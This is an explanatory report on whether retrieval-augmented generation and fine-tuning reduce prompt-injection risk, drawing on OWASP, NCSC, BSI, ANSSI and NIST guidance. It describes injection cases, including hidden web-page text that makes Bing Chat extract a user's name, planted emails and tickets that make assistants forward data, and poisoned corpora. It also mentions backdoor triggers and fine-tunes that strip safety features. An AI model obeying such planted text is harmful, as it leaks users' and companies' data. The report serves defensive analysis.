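# Whether retrieval-augmented generation and fine-tuning reduce prompt-injection risk

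## What are prompt injection, retrieval and fine-tuning?

Prompt injection is text that changes a language model's behaviour in a way its developer or user did not intend. It might make a translation program print something other than a translation, or make an email assistant forward private messages. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, and adds the best matches to the model's input before the model answers. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples. Both can make a model more accurate or better suited to a job, but OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, says that neither fully mitigates prompt injection.

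Suppose a company has a customer support assistant that both customers and support staff use. Its developer has instructed it to answer questions about the company's products and to keep internal information private. It retrieves from an internal wiki, which only employees can edit, and from customer tickets, which anyone can write. The developer has fine-tuned it on past support conversations. For now it can only reply in a chat window, but the company may later allow it to send email.

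### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It builds a reply by repeatedly predicting the next token from the tokens so far. The text it processes at once, called its context window, is a single sequence of tokens. For the company assistant, that sequence contains the developer's instructions, the customer's message, the retrieved wiki passages and tickets, and whatever the assistant has already written.

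A chat template wraps each message in special tokens that give its role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model's own replies. The result is still "a single flat token sequence", in the words of RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a textbook chapter on training chat models. The labels are tokens too, and the model learned in training what tends to follow them, so they influence the model but do not work like an access rule.

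Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how a model tells roles apart. They wrapped the same neutral snippets of web text in each role label in turn and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which label a token sat under. They then ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model. The model's private reasoning scored high as reasoning, and the scores hardly changed when they deleted every label or relabelled the whole conversation as user text. Writing style was enough to produce the internal signal that the label was supposed to produce. Ye and colleagues report the same pattern across other conversations, models and roles.

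The design of the model explains why this can happen. A model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. As Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, point out, a given token gets the same vector whether it appears in an instruction or in a document. Layers of "attention" then let each token's vector draw on the others. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, write the strength of that draw, in simplified form, as

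a_ij = (h_i · h_j) / √d

where h_i and h_j are the current vectors of tokens i and j, and d is the length of each vector. The formula has no term for where either token came from. Position and nearby labels do leave traces in the vectors, so a model can learn to treat a ticket differently from an instruction. It has to learn this from examples, though, and it can get it wrong.

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) set out to prove that no defence inside a model that uses the same embeddings for instructions and data can be perfect. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, an observer guessing which kind produced a given internal vector will have an error rate of at least ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of text never produce the same vectors and 0 if their vectors follow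 the same distribution. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible guesser is wrong 5% of the time. The starting vectors certainly overlap, because instructions and documents share words such as "the" and "write". Pant and colleagues assume, but do not derive, that the deeper vectors, which have absorbed context and drive the model's behaviour, also overlap. Their argument that an attacker can encode the same message in endlessly many ways, only some of which a finite training set can cover, is easier to accept. Even if both arguments hold, they rule out only a guarantee of perfect defence, and a model could still resist nearly every attack it meets.

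The result also doesn't cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or systems in which an outside program decides whether an action may go ahead. Some researchers have tried to build the missing boundary into the model itself. Zverev and colleagues rotate the vectors of all data tokens by 90 degrees so that the model can distinguish data from instructions starting at the first layer. Averaged across the models they tested, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injected texts and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Zhang and colleagues tag every token with its source, let the tag alter attention directly, and report attack success rates near zero on four datasets. Both approaches require changing the model's architecture and retraining it, so a company assistant built on a standard model has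 neither.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

People found prompt injection before it had a name. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* dates the company's private report to OpenAI to 3 May 2022. That September, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a sentence, followed the instructions in the sentence instead. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a program that pastes the form's contents into a query runs them. Developers building products on GPT-3 similarly pasted a user's text after their own instructions.

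Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the user's text to the database separately, as a parameter, which the database never interprets as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added a note in April 2023 that it looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with current architectures. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the two problems differ because a database engine handles commands and data in different ways, while a language model only ever predicts the next token.

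Goodside's examples were direct injection, in which the person using the model types the malicious text. In indirect injection, the text is in a document, web page, email or tool result that the model reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea, and retrieval was central to it. An attacker no longer needed access to the victim's chatbot and could instead put text where the chatbot's search would find it.

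They tried this on Bing Chat, on the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and on mock assistants they built with tools for search, email and memory. In one Bing Chat test, they hid text in the code of a web page that the user had open. The chatbot then coaxed the user into giving a name and offered a link that would have sent the name to the attacker. In the mock email program, an incoming message caused the assistant to look up the user's contacts and forward the message to them. Copilot was harder to attack, and the injections were much less effective inside larger programs. These qualitative demonstrations on systems from early 2023 show that such attacks are possible, but they don't measure how often the attacks work.

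Greshake and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker could plant text in the personal files or documentation that a retrieval system searches, not only on the public web. The company assistant is open to both direct and indirect injection. A customer who types a message meant to extract internal information is attempting direct injection. The attack is indirect if the customer plants instructions in a ticket that the assistant retrieves a week later while helping a member of staff, who may never see them.

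Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably, as Willison (2024) complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Willison defines prompt injection as attacking an application by joining untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as trying to subvert the safety filters of the model itself. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, from maxime.sh, reproduces these definitions. For example, talking a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon is jailbreaking, while getting the company assistant to disclose a wiki page is prompt injection.

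One attack can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak but complied when such text arrived through a web page. The distinction still matters for defence, because a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may still follow an injected instruction to forward an email, which is harmless in itself and wrong only because of who asked for it.

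### How a RAG system produces an answer

*A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (Oche, Folashade and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline whose basic design varies little across products. For example, a customer might ask the company assistant whether the shop will take back a kettle without a receipt.

1. Before any question arrives, software splits the wiki pages and tickets into chunks. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* puts the usual size at no more than a few hundred tokens. The file-search tool from OpenAI defaults to 800, with an overlap of 400 between neighbouring chunks.
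2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together, and a database stores the vectors.
3. The system turns the customer's question into a vector too, and ranks the chunks by similarity. A common score is the dot product, sim(x, d) = E_q(x) · E_p(d), where E_q and E_p are the encoders for questions and passages. A passage about returns can match a question about taking something back, even with no words in common. Many systems add a keyword search, because vectors can miss exact strings such as an error code. Some also use a slower model to rescore the leading candidates: Anthropic rescored 150 chunks and kept 20.
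4. The system inserts the top chunks into the context window, along with the developer's instructions and the question.
5. The model writes its answer, one token at a time, from everything in the window.

The relevance score in the third step doesn't depend on who wrote a chunk, so the system ranks a stranger's ticket the same way as a wiki page unless the developer adds a filter. After the fourth step, the ticket's words are ordinary tokens in the same sequence as the developer's instructions.

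Oche and colleagues give a slightly different formal definition, in which the generator reads each retrieved document z_i separately with the question x. The system then adds up the results, weighted by how well each document matched: P(y | x) = Σ P_ret(z_i | x) · P_gen(y | x, z_i), where y is the answer. Under this definition, a hostile document could corrupt only its own term in the sum. When all the chunks share one prompt, a sentence in one of them can also change what the model does with the rest.

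### How fine-tuning changes a model

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its predictions. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts them using pairs of a prompt x and a desired response y. For each pair, the training program calculates how improbable the current model finds the response:

L(θ) = − Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here θ stands for the weights and y_t for the t-th token of the response. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this over many examples. RLHF Book notes that a model's original training uses the same loss, except that in fine-tuning the sum skips the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to give responses rather than predict questions. Fine-tuning also takes smaller steps. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, used a peak learning rate (which sets the step size) of 0.0003 in the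 original training and 0.00001 in fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can take little data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the guide to a service the company is now winding down, reports improvements from fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples and suggests using historical or logged data.

Fine-tuning also teaches chat models to follow instructions. In RLHF Book's example, a fine-tuned model asked for the capital of France answers, while a model without fine-tuning might continue with more questions about capitals. Prompt injection exploits this tendency to follow instructions, so further fine-tuning does not automatically reduce the risk, though some kinds can.

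The effect of fine-tuning depends on its purpose and the choice of examples. Task fine-tuning makes a model better at a task, style or subject, with no security aim. The company assistant was fine-tuned this way, with customers' past questions as the prompts and the human agents' replies as the targets. A model can learn the company's tone and product names from these examples. Customers had little reason to plant instructions for a language model in messages to human agents, so the training loss seldom, if ever, penalised the assistant for obeying one.

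Defensive fine-tuning aims to make a model ignore instructions in untrusted content by training it on examples that contain attacks. *SecAlign* (2024) describes training that raises the probability of the desirable response to the legitimate instruction when an injected instruction is present. For the company assistant, a training example might contain a question about a kettle, a ticket with a planted instruction, and a reply that deals only with the kettle. The calculations can be the same as in task fine-tuning, so knowing only that a model was fine-tuned is very little help in judging its resistance to injection.

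### Why either method might be expected to help

Oche and colleagues credit retrieval with reducing invented facts, letting users trace answers to a source, and letting a company update the assistant's knowledge by editing documents instead of retraining the model. The security argument for retrieval builds on these advantages. An assistant that answers from a vetted wiki should be harder to trick into making a false claim about refunds, and staff can compare its answer with the page it cites.

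This is reasonable for the wiki, but it depends on somebody having vetted the text, and nobody vets the tickets. Accurate answers also don't show that the assistant resists injected instructions. It could give a correct, well-sourced answer about kettles and, in the same reply, follow an instruction in a ticket.

*Other Approaches* (Schulhoff, 2024), a page from an online course on prompting, calls fine-tuning "a highly effective defense" because the only prompt at the time of use is the user's input. If the model has learned its task through fine-tuning, there are no written instructions for an attacker to override or leak. On Willison's strict definition, such a system could not suffer prompt injection, since it never joins trusted text to untrusted text.

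This is most convincing for a narrow tool. If a model only sorts tickets into five categories, and its software rejects any other output, the worst an attacker can do is get a ticket misfiled. The company assistant, by contrast, writes free text and still gets written instructions from its developer, and retrieval places text from strangers beside those instructions.

Training can also teach a model to refuse some requests, even when security isn't the aim. Past support conversations probably include agents declining to read out another customer's address or to promise a refund outside the rules. A model trained on them may decline the same requests wherever they come from, without having to recognise an attack. This doesn't protect against requests that look like normal work. If the assistant can send email, a helpful agent would email someone a ticket summary when asked, and the old transcripts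 don't teach the model to follow that request when it comes from a member of staff but ignore it when it appears in a ticket.

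## What does OWASP say, and on what evidence?

OWASP's statement about retrieval and fine-tuning comes from its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of what it considers the ten most serious security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). Security practitioners contribute the entries and vote on their order, and prompt injection has ranked first in every edition since 2023. The list has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's guidance as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents.

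### One sentence from November 2024

The 2025 edition came out on 18 November 2024. In its entry on prompt injection, OWASP (2024) writes that RAG and fine-tuning "aim to make LLM outputs more relevant and accurate", but that "research shows that they do not fully mitigate prompt injection vulnerabilities". The web version, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, had the same wording in June 2026.

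OWASP's sentence claims only that some attacks can still succeed after a developer adds retrieval or fine-tuning. That would be true if these techniques cut an attack's success rate to a tenth, left it unchanged or raised it. Developers and vendors therefore can't cite OWASP as having found either that fine-tuning is useless against injection or that it gives partial protection, although "not fully" suggests the latter.

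OWASP also seems to mean only task fine-tuning, which aims to make outputs more relevant and accurate. The entry does not discuss defensive fine-tuning, which trains a model to resist prompt injection, although *SecAlign* dates from the same year. The entry's later, more general remark that "it is unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention for prompt injection" does apply to defensive fine-tuning.

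OWASP bases that doubt on the "stochastic influence" in how models work, meaning that they choose their words partly at random. This is not a very good reason, because a developer can make a model pick the most probable token every time, and it may then follow a planted instruction every time. The shared token sequence explains the problem better, and OWASP has since moved towards that explanation. Respan reports that OWASP describes prompt injection in its 2026 entry as having no clean equivalent to the parameterised query, the standard fix for SQL injection.

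In 2024 OWASP did give training a role against jailbreaking, which it classed as a form of prompt injection. Willison treats the two as separate. OWASP wrote that preventing jailbreaks requires "ongoing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms". Against prompt injection more generally, it recommended safeguards in the system prompt and in input handling.

### The research behind "research shows"

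The sentence has no citation attached to it. The entry ends with a list of 14 references, one of which is a duplicate, leaving 13 works:

- Four are academic papers on attacks, including the one by Greshake and colleagues on indirect injection.
- Three are web posts about particular attacks: two concern ChatGPT plugins, and one concerns instructions hidden in a CV.
- Three are surveys or taxonomies, including one from NIST, the US standards institute.
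- Two give advice on threat modelling and on designing software to limit the damage.
- One proposes a defence against jailbreaking, based on reminders to the model.

None of the titles refers to a test of retrieval or fine-tuning as a defence. The attacks by Greshake and colleagues support the retrieval half of the claim, because one working example is enough to show that adding retrieved text is not a complete fix. But one example doesn't establish whether retrieval makes attacks more or less likely on average.

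OWASP gives less evidence for its claim about fine-tuning than for its claim about retrieval-augmented generation. The closest reference, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, covers attacks on models that had already been trained further to refuse harmful requests. That training is neither fine-tuning for a task nor fine-tuning to resist injected instructions, and the attacks are jailbreaks. OWASP lists more relevant references under other risks. Its supply-chain entry includes *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (RLHF is training based on people's ratings of a model's answers), which is about using fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards.

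OWASP's claim is modest enough that it is very probably right, even though the entry cites little evidence. A stronger claim, such as that the two methods barely help, would need experiments comparing the same assistant with and without them, and the entry cites none.

### What OWASP recommends instead

OWASP lists seven measures that can reduce the impact of prompt injection:

1. Constrain the model's behaviour. The system prompt should state its role and limits and tell it to ignore attempts to change its core instructions.
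2. Define the format of the output, and use ordinary code to check that each output fits.
3. Filter inputs and outputs. For a RAG system, this includes checking whether the retrieved text is relevant, whether the answer rests on it, and whether the answer addresses the question.
4. Enforce least privilege, which means giving the model only the access its task requires. Sensitive functions should stay in code, under the application's own credentials.
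5. Require a person's approval for high-risk actions.
6. Separate untrusted content from the rest and label it clearly.
7. Attack the system in regular tests, treating the model as an untrusted user.

Of these measures, system-prompt rules and labels on untrusted text help only if the model follows them, and Ye and colleagues found that writing style can override labels. Least privilege and human approval limit the damage even after the model has followed an attacker's instructions.

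Neither retrieval nor fine-tuning is on the list, but OWASP recommends both elsewhere in the same document, for other purposes. In the entry on data poisoning, it suggests fine-tuning on specific datasets to get more accurate outputs, and RAG to reduce invented facts. It also suggests storing information supplied by users in a vector database, so that developers can change it without retraining the model. This makes sense as a precaution against poisoning, because the company in the running example can delete a bad ticket from a database in seconds, whereas removing its influence from a trained model is much harder. But retrieval also puts the ticket's exact words in the context window, where they can act as an instruction.

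OWASP describes this danger in one of the entry's nine attack scenarios. An attacker modifies a document in a repository that a RAG application searches. When a user's question retrieves that document, the instructions in it make the model's output misleading. An attacker would need an employee's account to do this to the company's wiki, but a customer could put the same text in a ticket without one.

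OWASP offers the scenario as an illustration and gives no success rate, and the only harm it describes is a misleading answer. In another scenario, a direct injection into a customer support chatbot that can query private data stores and send emails leads to unauthorised access. OWASP attributes such differences in harm to the business context and how much agency the developer has given the model. A planted sentence that is only a nuisance in one application could therefore cause a data breach in another.

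### The 2026 edition

OWASP (2026) released the next edition on 3 August 2026. Two security vendors have published long accounts of it, Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. Neither account quotes the sentence about RAG and fine-tuning or reports that OWASP has dropped it, so people who cite the sentence should attribute it to the 2025 edition.

The advice around it has clearly changed. In 2024 OWASP said it was unclear whether foolproof prevention existed. The new edition, in a passage that Invicti quotes, advises developers to give up on making a model that "cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding software so that a fooled model can't do serious damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises the recommendation for prompt injection similarly, saying that developers should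 assume the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail and should limit what the model may do and where its outputs may go.

The assumption that the model will be fooled is a rule for designing systems, and OWASP does not present it as a measurement. The rule is sensible even for a well-trained model. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker who finds a text that works can use it again. Still, cutting the success rate from 10% to 0.1% would be valuable to the company, because it would stop most attackers who try once or twice. Fine-tuning can therefore be worth the money, but the company shouldn't let the assistant do anything whose safety depends on the model never being fooled.

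The 2026 edition also covers how long an attack can last. Invicti reports that an injection written to a model's persistent memory or to a RAG corpus survives the session and affects every later interaction that reads from that store. An application may load its memory into every new session, but a chunk in a corpus has an effect only when it ranks high enough to be retrieved for somebody's question. A planted ticket about a rare kettle part might go unretrieved for months, while one that resembles common questions about refunds could come up daily. The company could increase the risk by letting the assistant save summaries of solved tickets to the wiki, because a customer's instruction could then end up in the store that only employees are supposed to edit.

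### Why prompt injection is still first

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026 the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort them. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. The project's co-chair, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years there had been enough data to use in the decision. The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%.

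On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten. The weight of the vote kept it first. OWASP's explanation for the gap, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti repeats this and concludes that the low counts mean "the defenses are working". The alternative is that practitioners overrate the risk. It helps to break the count into its parts:

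recorded incidents = attempts × success rate × share reported × share labelled as prompt injection

OWASP's explanation, that defences stop most attacks, is plausible, and practitioners are in a position to know because they see blocked attacks that never reach a public database. But companies also fight data leaks hard, and have done so for much longer, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks high on both the vote and the incident record. Strong defence would therefore have to keep prompt injection low on the incident record without doing the same for data leaks. The explanation is also in some tension with OWASP's advice that developers assume the model will be fooled. The two are consistent if most of the protection comes from limits on what a fooled model can do, but excessive agency (models with more power than they need) also ranks as a major source of damage in the incident record,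 which suggests that many companies lack such limits.

Some evidence also suggests that practitioners overrate the risk. Mend.io observes that they are calibrated to risks that involve an attacker. The same voters ranked misinformation near the bottom of the list, though it ranked near the top of the incident record. If they underrated failures without an attacker, they may have overrated failures with one. There may also have been few attempts, because until recently few assistants could do anything worth an attacker's effort.

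The last two terms of the equation could lower the count even if neither explanation were right. Staff who never see the planted ticket can't report it. If a planted email makes an assistant forward private messages, the incident fits under prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Respan says excessive agency covers damaging actions whatever caused the model to misbehave, so someone classifying incidents could reasonably put many successful injections in that category.

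We would need a count of attempts, or a comparison of well-defended and poorly defended companies, to choose between these explanations. OWASP's method, as these accounts describe it, includes neither. Invicti's conclusion therefore goes too far, and so would concluding that injection is a minor risk. Prompt injection's first-place ranking is best read as the judgement of people who work on the problem. The ranking also can't show whether retrieval or fine-tuning reduces the risk, because the method as described doesn't separate applications that use them from those that don't.

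OWASP's recommended measures against misinformation include grounding outputs in authoritative and current sources, as retrieval from a vetted wiki does. Misinformation moved from ninth to seventh place in OWASP's 2026 ranking, and would be much higher if the ranking used only incidents. The company may therefore be right that retrieval makes its assistant safer overall, even though it is wrong to think it has dealt with prompt injection.

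### How OWASP divides the subject

Much of what OWASP says about retrieval and fine-tuning appears outside its entry on prompt injection. Four entries cover these topics, and the table lists their ranks in both editions and Respan's description of their 2026 coverage.

| Entry | 2025 | 2026 | What it covers | Example for the company assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways | A ticket tells the assistant to reveal a wiki page |
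| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Damaging actions made possible by too many functions, permissions or too much autonomy | The assistant can email anyone without approval |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Manipulated data in training, fine-tuning or retrieval, and fine-tuning that removes safety behaviour or plants a trigger | Someone slips false conversations into the fine-tuning data |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Flaws in similarity search and in access to the stored vectors | A search returns another customer's ticket |

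The categories overlap. A ticket with a planted instruction is a prompt injection and also poisons the corpus, while a ticket that contains a false statement about refunds but no instruction is only poisoning. Respan notes that many attacks on vectors and embeddings also work without instructions in the retrieved text. In embedding inversion, for example, an attacker reconstructs the original text from its stored vector. Training a model to ignore planted instructions does not stop attacks that contain none, so a low attack success rate in an injection test does not show that the whole retrieval system is secure.

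In these other entries, OWASP treats fine-tuning mostly as a source of danger, whereas LLM01:2025 presents it as an incomplete defence. In one scenario from the 2025 edition, an attacker fine-tunes a popular open model to remove key safety features while keeping its scores on safety benchmarks high, then publishes it for others to use. OWASP also warns about malicious LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers download and attach to a model. The company would face this second risk if it had bought its fine-tuning as an adapter from a supplier it had not checked.

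Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and the vote and the incidents both supported the higher ranking. Respan's example of excessive functionality is an extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send email from it. OWASP recommends cutting the tools, functions and permissions available to the model, which neither retrieval nor fine-tuning does.

### The separate list for agents

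In December 2025 OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. An agent is a model that can take actions through tools. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives goal hijacking and rogue agents as examples of risks on the new list that have no equivalent in a single exchange with a chatbot. According to Invicti and Mend.io, OWASP applies the LLM list when the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list once the model acts through tools, keeps memory between sessions, and has effects further downstream.

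The company assistant is a component for now. If the company lets it send email, both lists will apply, even if the model, wiki and tickets stay the same. A planted instruction that today could only distort a reply might then lead the assistant to take a series of steps, such as looking up a customer, writing a message and sending it.

CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes the risks on the LLM list as limited to the session and assigns persistence through stored memory to the agentic list. This division is a little too neat, because the LLM list's 2026 entry on prompt injection also covers text that persists in memory or a RAG corpus. A company whose assistant has no tools therefore still has to consider how long a planted document will stay in its collection.

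Both lists come from OWASP's GenAI Security Project. OWASP also runs the AI Exchange, which covers the security and privacy of AI systems in general. It gave both projects "flagship" status in March 2025, according to its *AI Security Overview*. The AI Exchange contributes more directly to formal rules than the Top 10 does. OWASP reports that the Exchange has contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and 50 pages to the standards that support the European Union's AI Act.

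## What do governments and standards bodies say?

National cyber agencies and standards bodies broadly agree with OWASP that neither retrieval-augmented generation nor fine-tuning fully prevents prompt injection, and some explain why in more detail. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published the fullest argument. The German and French agencies say more about retrieval, and the US standards institute NIST says more about training. All of these documents are guidance or voluntary standards, not laws.

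### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, has noticed that many security professionals with a background in web applications assume prompt injection is much like SQL injection. In a post of 8 December 2025, David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads people to expect a fix that doesn't exist. The argument has three steps:

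1. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection because a database carries out commands but only stores or compares values. If a command arrives in the place of a customer's name, the database treats it as an odd name.
2. A language model, which only predicts the next token, has no separate operation for carrying out an instruction. A programmer therefore has nothing to switch off when the model reads a customer's ticket.
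3. Training a model to put its instructions above anything in the data, or marking the data for it, therefore tries to "overlay" a distinction on a technology that lacks one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

The same contrast appears in another old security problem, the buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for and the excess can end up running as code. CERT.at (2025), Austria's national computer emergency team, notes in a post about language models that the best remedy is a programming language that manages memory safely by itself. Anti-virus software that looked for known attack code was less effective. Defensive fine-tuning is closer to the anti-virus software, although it can also teach a model to resist attacks absent from its training examples.

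NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes the lack of separate channels for data and instructions as "a similar flaw" to the one behind SQL injection. The NCSC's David C agrees about the cause but warns against assuming that the same fix will work. A developer who read only NIST's remark might look for a language-model equivalent of the parameterised query.

David C argues from how models work. His main example is a hypothetical job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, and the post gives no success rates for trained models. It does mention that Microsoft made injection harder by marking the data, so the overlay can help. Like the proof that Pant and colleagues attempted, the argument is about guarantees and does not show how often a trained model fails.

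### The inherently confusable deputy

David C suggests treating prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem instead. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges manipulates into using its privileges on their behalf. For example, a customer can't open the company's internal wiki, but the assistant can. If the customer's ticket causes the assistant to quote a wiki page, the customer has in effect used the assistant's access.

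Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check the permissions of whoever made the request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no such repair is available inside the model. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker who can reach the model can also use every tool it controls. The main protection should come from ordinary code that limits what the system can do, including a rule that ties the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Logs also help, because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and repeated failed tool calls may reveal them before they succeed.

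David C says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". Whether the risk is tolerable depends on the size and kind of the possible loss as well as on the model. The company could probably live with an assistant that drafts replies for staff to check, or one that occasionally grants an undeserved £20 refund. But it could not undo a leak of its whole customer database, so even a very low failure rate might be too high for an assistant that can export that database. Fine-tuning could make some unacceptable uses acceptable, provided the company can estimate how often the fine-tuned model still fails.

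In the post, David C writes that the risk "can't be mitigated" but also recommends ways to reduce it. These statements are consistent only if "mitigated" means "removed", so quoting the word without explanation could mislead readers. OWASP's phrase "do not fully mitigate" is clearer.

### Retrieval as a control on access

The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, both see a security advantage in retrieval, but more for controlling access to information than for resisting injection. ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024) explains that the structure of neural networks makes it impossible to give users different access rights to a model's training data, but developers can set such rights on documents the system fetches at the time of use. ANSSI advises developers to assume that anyone who can use a trained model could extract its training data,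 and to train it only on data its users are allowed to see.

The company fine-tuned its assistant on past support conversations. If those contain customers' addresses, ANSSI's advice would be to leave them out of the training data. The company could instead keep the addresses in a database and limit search results according to who is asking. BSI (2024) likewise recommends retrieval to enforce roles and rights, and adds that users can check an answer against the retrieved passages.

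Access rights limit what a successful direct injection can reveal. If a search on a customer's behalf never returns internal wiki pages, the customer can't get the assistant to quote them, however they phrase the request. Indirect injection can get around this limit. When a staff member asks a question, the search runs with that person's rights, so the context window may contain both internal pages and a ticket in which a customer has planted an instruction.

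Both agencies also treat retrieved text as a route for attack. ANSSI tells organisations to list every external data source and assess how far they trust it. BSI writes that models are particularly vulnerable when they process information from insecure sources. In its hypothetical example, a developer uploads a 20-page datasheet for a paid game to a gaming forum, with an instruction to recommend the game buried in the middle. Teenagers who use a language model to search the forum then get a recommendation to buy the game, although free alternatives exist. BSI does not estimate how often such an attack would work.

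NIST has more experimental research to draw on, and treats retrieval only as an attack surface. It uses the term "resource control" for an attacker's ability to change the documents or web pages that a model will read. The studies it cites include one in which planted documents led a RAG system to give answers the attacker chose to particular questions, and another in which attack text survived document splitting and filtering. NIST also points out that a system's own users can sometimes get database rows by asking for them, even when the developer intended the model to give only a general summary.

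BSI's guide of November 2025 is more favourable to retrieval. It covers "evasion attacks", BSI's category for manipulated inputs, which includes prompt injection. Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* lists "RAG with trusted retrieval" among the recommended technical controls, alongside filters and sandboxing. The recommendation applies only to trusted sources, which might include the company's wiki but clearly don't include the tickets.

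According to the guide, even all the recommended controls together only make attacks take more effort and do less harm; they don't guarantee immunity. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026) notes that BSI compiled its findings from public sources. The guide is therefore useful as expert judgement about which defences to combine, but it offers no new test evidence that trusted retrieval lowers attack success rates.

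BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections*, a warning issued in July 2023, called the attack an "intrinsic vulnerability" of applications built on language models. BSI issued it because working demonstrations were appearing online more and more often. The dangers it listed included attackers breaking out of an agent's isolated environment and taking full control of the computer. More than two years later, BSI warned that even the leading AI providers struggled to defend against such attacks, according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*.

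### Training as a defence and as a way in

NIST's mitigations for indirect injection include fine-tuning a model for a specific task and training it to trust some parts of its prompt more than others. NIST also says that current mitigations "do not offer full protection against all attacker techniques", so its inclusion of fine-tuning does not necessarily contradict OWASP, which says that fine-tuning for relevance and accuracy is not enough. Task-specific fine-tuning is likely to help most with narrow, single-purpose models, which the company's assistant is not.

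BSI also recommends adversarial training, which uses manipulated texts as training examples, but less strongly than limits on access. Its 2024 guide uses "should" for strong recommendations and "can" for optional ones. BSI writes that operators should restrict the rights of applications built on language models, and that adversarial training "can also be helpful".

BSI cites thin evidence for adversarial training. It refers to a 2019 publication, three years older than the term "prompt injection", and to models with a mathematical guarantee that sufficiently small changes to the input won't change the output. Such a guarantee could help against misspellings meant to fool a spam filter, but it would not cover a planted instruction, which can be a whole paragraph. BSI also says training on human ratings can make models more robust, but elsewhere in the guide it says prompt injections can get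 round rules taught this way. Both statements can be true if the training helps against some attacks and not others.

The same agencies treat training as something an attacker can exploit:

- NIST reports that a hidden trigger in a pre-trained model can survive later fine-tuning by the organisation that uses it, and even additional safety training. The company therefore can't count on its own fine-tuning to clean up a compromised model.
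- BSI warns that attackers could submit large numbers of ratings to a chatbot that learns from user feedback, and so influence its future answers.
- ANSSI advises against letting a model learn continuously from what users send it. Developers should retrain it in a separate environment, on data they have selected and tested.

NIST's most useful advice for a buyer of fine-tuned models may be about testing. It warns that new defences often look very powerful until somebody invents an attack they weren't built for, and asks researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. It also asks them to measure robustness and accuracy together, because improving one can worsen the other. For example, an assistant trained to ignore every request in a support ticket would resist injection well but fail customers with reasonable requests.

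### The shared baseline

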